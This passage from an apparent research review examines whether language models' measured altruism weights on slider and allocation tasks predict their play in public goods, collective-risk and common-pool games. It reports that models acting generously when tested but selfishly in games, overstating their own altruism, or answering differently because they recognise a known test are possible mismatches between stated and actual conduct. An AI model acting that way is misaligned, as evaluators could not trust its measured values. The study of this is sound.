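The following procedure addresses the problems above. It uses the nine-option form and presents each item in a separate conversation, so earlier answers can't influence later ones.

1. **Fix the roles.** State who receives each payoff, that the other is an anonymous participant with no choices to make, and what a point is worth. If the model will act for users, run a second version in which "own payoff" goes to the user.
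2. **Check that the model reads the payoffs correctly.** Ask how much each person would get from a particular option. Some runs should also list the other's payoff first, to catch models that swap the numbers.
3. **Reverse the options.** Run every item in both orders and count how often the model picks the same payoff pair. Report the two angles separately.
4. **Rescale the payoffs.** Multiplying every payoff by 2 and adding 14 turns 85/15 into 184/44. Linear choosers and people who want equality should answer as before. The centre moves from 50 to 114, so subtract 114 when calculating the angle, and double the vector-length cut-off to 70.
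5. **Reword the items.** Write about ten neutral versions, as Einwiller and colleagues did. Some could ask what each person receives, and others what the model allocates.
6. **Repeat each version.** Use the temperature and system prompt that the model will have in practice. Ten repeats are enough to show whether an answer is firm. If option probabilities are available, they can replace the repeats for a model that answers directly.
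7. **Check consistency before averaging.** Combine one answer to each item into a set of six, and apply the vector-length and transitivity checks to every set. Report how many sets fail, along with the number of refusals and invalid answers.

Asking six items in two orders, with two payoff scales, ten wordings and ten repeats, takes 2,400 short answers per model. If the average angle varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 6°, ten wordings give a standard error of about 1.9°. More repeats of the same wordings won't reduce it much, so the answers shouldn't be counted as 2,400 participants.

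If reversing or rescaling the options moves a model into another category, the researcher should report the range of angles instead of a category. If the angle stays the same but the answers to individual items change, the model has no stable preference on those items, and the matching angles are a coincidence.

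## Whether a model's measured weight holds in games

A language model might give the same answers on an allocation task however the questions are ordered or worded, yet not act on those answers when it has a partner. If the task measures the weight a model puts on someone else's payoff, that weight should predict what the model does when the same payoffs arise in a game.

For example, suppose two players each have 10 tokens and decide how many to contribute. Every token contributed returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the other player. If the other player always contributes 5, the agent's choice has these results:

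| Agent's contribution | Agent's payoff | Other player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 16 |

These payoff pairs lie on a straight line in the allocation plane, so they could be an item on the slider measure. Each token contributed lowers the agent's payoff by 0.4 and raises the other player's by 0.8. A linear chooser therefore contributes everything if α is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below, whether the prompt describes a division of money or a game.

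Abels and colleagues estimated the preferences of Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B twice, once from elicitation tasks and once from their play in three social dilemmas. Without instructions about what to value, all three models weighted both people about equally in the tasks but put almost no weight on the partner in the games.

### The utility function and the choice model

Abels and colleagues describe preferences with a function that adds equality and the environment to the two payoffs:

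U = m × [(1 − w) × own payoff + w × partner's payoff] − q × |own − partner's| + e × environment

Here w is the share of concern that goes to the partner, so a w of 0.5 means an α of 1. The weights on money, equality and the environment are m, q and e, whose absolute values add up to one. A negative q means the agent likes inequality. Choices can raise or lower the environment score, but it never counts toward anyone's earnings.

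An agent can also make a selfish-looking move because it misjudges the consequences, so the researchers estimate preferences together with a model of how the agent chooses:

1. The agent values each action either by looking ahead to the end of the game, with less weight on later rounds, or by looking only at the current round. One parameter gives the share of decisions of the second kind.
2. A logit rule with a sensitivity λ, like the one fitted to Sam's answers, turns these values into probabilities.
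3. A bonus or penalty applies to repeating the previous action.
4. With a small probability, the agent ignores all of this and picks at random.

The elicitation tasks are one-shot, so there the choice model needs only the sensitivity and the random picks.

### Fifteen tasks and three games

The fifteen elicitation tasks contain 220 choices. In six of them, the model divides money between itself and a passive recipient. These tasks include the slider's six primary items, 52 two-option SVO choices, the 39 choices from Bruhin and colleagues' experiment, and a version of the equality equivalence test. The other nine involve an environmental cause. Since each estimate combines all the tasks, the study doesn't show how well the slider angle alone would have done.

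The three games last one to five rounds, and each player receives 10 new tokens per round:

- **Public goods game:** Contributions work as in the example, with returns that vary between scenarios.
- **Collective-risk dilemma:** If the two contributions don't reach a threshold, both players may lose part of the tokens they kept.
- **Common-pool resource dilemma:** Both players draw on a shared stock that regrows but can collapse.

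The partner is a script that follows a simple rule, such as always contributing 5 or copying the agent's last move, and the agent's prompt includes the rule. For each game, the researchers used 500 scenarios. They ran 100 of them ten times and the other 400 once, which gives 1,400 runs per game for each model and set of instructions.

### What the gap predicts in one choice

In the tasks, w was about 0.5 for all three models, and they behaved like joint-gain maximisers. In the games, w was close to zero. The weight on the environment was also lower in the games, and the weight on equality was close to zero in both settings.

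An agent with a w of 0.5 has an α of 1, so in the example it contributes all 10 tokens and the payoffs are 10/16. An agent with a w of 0 contributes nothing, and the payoffs are 14/8. When both players earn at the same rate and the environment isn't at stake, the α needed to contribute in the last round ranges from 0.03 to 0.90 across the study's scenarios, so an agent with an α of 1 should contribute everything in all of them.

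Errors would narrow the difference only slightly. With a λ of 20, which is plausible under the study's assumptions, the first agent would contribute 8.1 tokens on average and the second 0.8. If the first agent made more errors, its average would fall towards 5, the average of random choice, but never below it. So a model that regularly contributes less than half in such a scenario can't be an equal-weight agent that makes errors.

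The function doesn't allow w to be negative, so a slightly hostile agent, one that would give up a little of its own payoff to reduce its partner's, could also get an estimate near zero.

### The last round

In a game with several rounds, a generous agent might contribute little because it plans badly, or a selfish one might contribute a lot to get its partner to contribute later. Abels and colleagues therefore used the preferences and error rates from the elicitation tasks to predict choices only in the final round, when there are no later decisions to plan for.

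The gap remained in all nine combinations of model and game, with the models earning more for themselves than the elicitation tasks predicted. The gap was clearest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they earned a lot and left the partner with little. Gemma showed the same pattern more weakly.

Earlier planning could affect the last round if a model simply repeated its previous move. But even a selfish agent has reason to contribute early when its partner copies its moves. In the example, contributing a token lowers the agent's payoff by 0.4 now and raises it by 0.8 in the next round. Repeating that contribution in the last round would make the agent look more generous.

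The public goods game gives the clearest evidence because selfishness and generosity can look alike in the other two. In the collective-risk dilemma, if missing the threshold carries a 90% risk of losing everything, a selfish player would contribute up to 9 tokens to reach it. In one version of the common-pool game, a selfish player whose partner puts in 6 units of effort does best by putting in only 3 of a possible 10, because more effort lowers the return on every unit. Both choices also benefit the partner. Partners earned more in these two games than in the public goods game, but that difference is compatible with a w near zero.

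### Possible explanations

Perhaps a game makes a model think of a contest. The wording doesn't encourage this, since every scenario describes a community contribution or effort on a community resource. But the prompts report both players' running earnings after each round, which could suggest keeping score. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game, so the effect of wording is unknown. It could be large, since Cook and colleagues moved offers towards zero by presenting a dictator game as a currency trade.

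Beliefs about the partner are a weaker explanation, at least in the public goods game. The prompt discloses the partner's rule, and contributing a token lowers the agent's payoff by 0.4 and raises the partner's by 0.8 whatever the partner does. But a model may care less about a partner who contributes nothing than about a stranger who has done nothing wrong. People's weights were also lower in a prisoner's dilemma than in dictator games in Aksoy and Weesie's experiment.

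The other person's situation also differs. A passive recipient has only what the model allocates, while a game partner gets 10 tokens every round and makes their own choices. A model might reasonably share more with the recipient because the partner can look after themselves.

The gap could also arise because the model recognises the tasks. Ten of the fifteen come from published instruments, where the well-known result is that people share. The public goods game is also well known, and its textbook solution for a selfish player is to contribute nothing. A model that gave the best-known answer in each setting would look generous in the tasks and selfish in the games, even if it had no weight of its own on others' payoffs. Comparing the model's choices in the five new tasks with those in the ten published ones would partly test this.

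Finally, the models may have reasoned for different lengths of time in the elicitation tasks and the games. Abels and colleagues asked for low reasoning effort in the elicitation tasks but don't report a setting for the games. The amount of reasoning could affect cooperation. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o played a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move in turn, and cooperated as first mover 97% of the time, compared with 30% for people. Two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated. The models differ in other ways too, so reasoning may not be the cause.

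The same experiment suggests that asking a model about its beliefs may not resolve this. As first movers, people cooperated 30% of the time and expected 33% of others to do so, while GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time but expected only 53% of others to.

### Instructed weights carry over better

Abels and colleagues also gave the models 24 personas, each a short description of what to value. For example, one persona weighs its own and other people's material well-being equally, and another cares only about the environment. Every persona translates into target values for w, m, q and e, except one that values nothing. The researchers could compare these targets with the estimates.

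| Setting | Correlation between target and estimate |
|---|---|
| Collective-risk dilemma | 0.92 |
| Public goods game | 0.89 |
| Common-pool resource dilemma | 0.87 |
| Elicitation tasks | 0.83 |

The models followed extreme instructions about altruism well in both settings. When the target for w was 0, the average estimate was 0.05 in the games and 0.01 in the tasks. When the target was 1, the averages were 0.93 and 0.96. The models can therefore put a high weight on a partner's payoff in these games if the prompt tells them to, so an inability to work out which moves help the partner is unlikely to explain the gap without a persona.

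The correlations make the estimates look closer to their targets than they are, because they pool all four parameters and many of the targets are at the ends of the scale, where a model only has to get the broad direction right. Intermediate instructions were harder to tell apart. In the games, targets of 0.33 and 0.50 for the weight on money produced average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. Some instructions also worked in one game but not in another. Personas instructed to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.42 in the common-pool game.

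These departures from the targets were at least partly systematic. Preferences estimated from some of a model's choices predicted its other choices in the same game better than the target values did, even when the researchers re-estimated the error and planning parameters.

### From one game to another

Abels and colleagues found that preference parameters estimated in one game also helped predict choices in the others without adjustment. The transferred parameters usually predicted the chosen action at least as well as an ideal agent that has the persona's target preferences and plans perfectly. The exceptions were Qwen's choices in the common-pool game, and Muse's choices in the public goods game when predicted from the common-pool game. Parameters from the collective-risk dilemma best predicted choices in the other two games.

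This is good evidence that the estimates capture more than behavior specific to one game. But the ideal agent is easy to beat on some measures, because it treats almost every choice as certain and a single unexpected move counts heavily against it. The games also share a format, with the same 10 tokens, similar wording and scripted partners. A negotiation with another language model would be a harder test of whether the estimates transfer.

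The personas also make transfer easier, because a model told to help others gets the same instruction in every game. Much of what carries over is therefore the instruction. This may be why estimates from the elicitation tasks matched those from the games better here than they did without personas. For Gemma and Qwen, the two sets of altruism estimates correlated strongly. The match was worse for the weights on money and the environment.

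A developer who assigns a persona can therefore reasonably use an elicitation task to check that the model has understood an instruction about altruism. The task is much weaker evidence of how a model will play without such an instruction.

### Why other studies find inequality aversion

Abels and colleagues found almost no inequality aversion, while Cook and colleagues estimated that most of their models dislike inequality more than people do. Two studies of the ultimatum game also found a strong dislike of being ahead. *LLM economicus?* (2024) estimated higher guilt (dislike of being ahead) and lower envy (dislike of being behind) in language models than in people. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), a Gemma model had a guilt parameter of 0.54 and an envy parameter of 0.45.

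These numbers are easier to compare if we convert guilt and envy to altruism weights, as in Nora's case. Lu and colleagues' estimates can go in the same table if we ignore a small term for Kantian morality, the tendency to choose what one would want everyone to choose.

| Source | Who chose | α when ahead | α when behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | People, three games | 0.32 | −0.14 |
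| Lu and colleagues | GPT-4o, the same games | 1.56 | −0.03 |
| *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* | Gemma, ultimatum game | 1.18 | −0.31 |
| Abels and colleagues | Three models, elicitation tasks | about 1 | about 1 |
| Abels and colleagues | The same models, games | about 0 | about 0 |

When the model is ahead, the results from the elicitation tasks are close to those for GPT-4o and Gemma. All of them imply that the model values the other's payoff about as much as its own or more. The results differ mainly when the model is behind. In Abels and colleagues' tasks, the models would still help someone who has more, so the weight they give the other's payoff hardly depends on who is ahead, and their estimated inequality aversion is near zero.

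The choice of task probably explains part of this. A responder who rejects a low ultimatum offer may be punishing the proposer, but the Fehr–Schmidt function counts the rejection as envy. In tasks where the recipient is passive, the model has nothing to punish.

A joint-gain maximiser doesn't care how a fixed pot is divided, so even a tiny preference for equality will lead it to an equal split. The usual Fehr–Schmidt function, with a non-negative envy parameter, can explain the same split only if the guilt parameter is at least 0.5. Cook and colleagues' equal splits are therefore compatible with either strong inequality aversion or a large concern for others combined with very little inequality aversion. Tasks in which the giver loses more or less than the recipient gains can separate the two, and Abels and colleagues used many of these.

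The studies also tested different language models, which may account for the rest. Nobody has yet given the same models both sets of tasks. The human benchmark also varies. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* describes the human pattern as more envy than guilt, but the people in Lu and colleagues' comparison had more guilt (0.24) than envy (0.16).

### Self-descriptions and forced choices

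An easier way to measure a model's altruism is to ask the model about it. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared self-descriptions with choices in 24 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model rated itself from 1 to 7 on 15 statements about altruism. In 17 scenarios, it also chose between a self-interested option and an altruistic one, such as relaxing on a free Saturday or helping a neighbour move.

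The models rated themselves 5.65 on average, which Andric converts to 77.5% of the scale. They chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. Andric interprets the 11.9-percentage-point gap as overconfidence and finds it in three quarters of the models.

The size of this gap means little, because the two percentages measure different things. A self-rating of 5.65 out of 7 is not a prediction that the model will choose the altruistic option 77.5% of the time. Making the scenarios harder or easier would have widened or closed the gap without changing the self-ratings. The scenarios also asked the models to advise a friend, so a recommendation to keep the money may reflect concern for the friend's interests.

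The correlation is more informative, because it shows whether models that describe themselves as more altruistic also choose the altruistic option more often. It was 0.36 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.66), which is slightly higher than the usual correlation between SVO and cooperation in people but not statistically significant with only 24 models. The study therefore leaves open whether self-descriptions predict choices. It also doesn't test how a model behaves in a game, because it has no partner who can respond.

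### A partner weight that isn't an altruism weight

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, November 2026) reported an average weight on the partner of 0.21 for language model agents and 0.34 for people. The weight measures something other than altruism, so these figures don't directly compare how altruistic the two groups are.

The researchers paired 800 agents, all running Llama 3.3 70B, and compared them with 764 people who had done the same task. Each member of a pair picks a location from 1 to 9. Higher-numbered locations offer larger rewards but a greater risk of a predator attack, which takes away points. The pair ends up halfway between the two choices, and both members receive the same result.

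Since the payoffs are always equal, own payoff + α × other's payoff equals (1 + α) × own payoff. Every linear chooser with an α above −1 therefore ranks the locations the same way, so the task can't reveal α. Okada and colleagues instead estimate how strongly the agent is pulled towards the location it expects the partner to choose. At a weight of 0 the agent ignores this expectation, and at 1 it aims for the expected location. An agent could have a high weight because it respects the partner's attitude to risk or because it likes to agree.

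The average weight of 0.21 also depends on the personas, which set the agents' attitudes to risk and don't mention the partner. The weight was 0.39 for a cautious agent with a neutral one, 0.31 for two risk-takers, 0.12 for a risk-taker with a cautious agent, and 0.00 for a risk-taker with a neutral one. A different mix of pairs would have given a different average, so 0.21 isn't a general measure of Llama.

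The study does show that similar behaviour can come about in different ways. Agents and people both moved towards their partners on average, but the average doesn't show how differently they adjusted. People adjusted strongly when they were far from their partner and responded to the partner's last move, while agents adjusted only weakly to distance and showed no detectable response to the last move.

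### The comparison with people

In humans, SVO scores correlate with cooperation in games at only about 0.24 to 0.32, so a defender of elicitation tasks can argue that a weak correlation in language models would not be unusual.

This is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses a model's score because it fails to predict a particular move. But the human correlations measure whether people with higher scores cooperate more than people with lower scores, while Abels and colleagues show that the same model needs a different weight in each setting. Both findings can be true. If every model's w were lower in games than in the tasks by the same amount, the scores would still rank the models perfectly but would overstate how much each one gives.

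Noise is also a more plausible explanation for mismatches between scores and play in people, because researchers usually compare a person's score with only a few moves. Abels and colleagues estimated each model's preferences from 1,400 games, so chance variation in a few choices can't explain a drop from weighting the other player's payoff equally to giving it almost no weight.

It is still unclear whether ranking language models by their measured weight predicts how they rank in games. The three models that Abels and colleagues tested had nearly the same w in the tasks, so they can't be meaningfully ranked by it. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara and colleagues found no link between slider scores and play, but eight models are far too few to detect a correlation as weak as the one in humans. Researchers could enlarge the sample by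 giving a few models many personas, but they would then mostly be measuring how well the models follow instructions.
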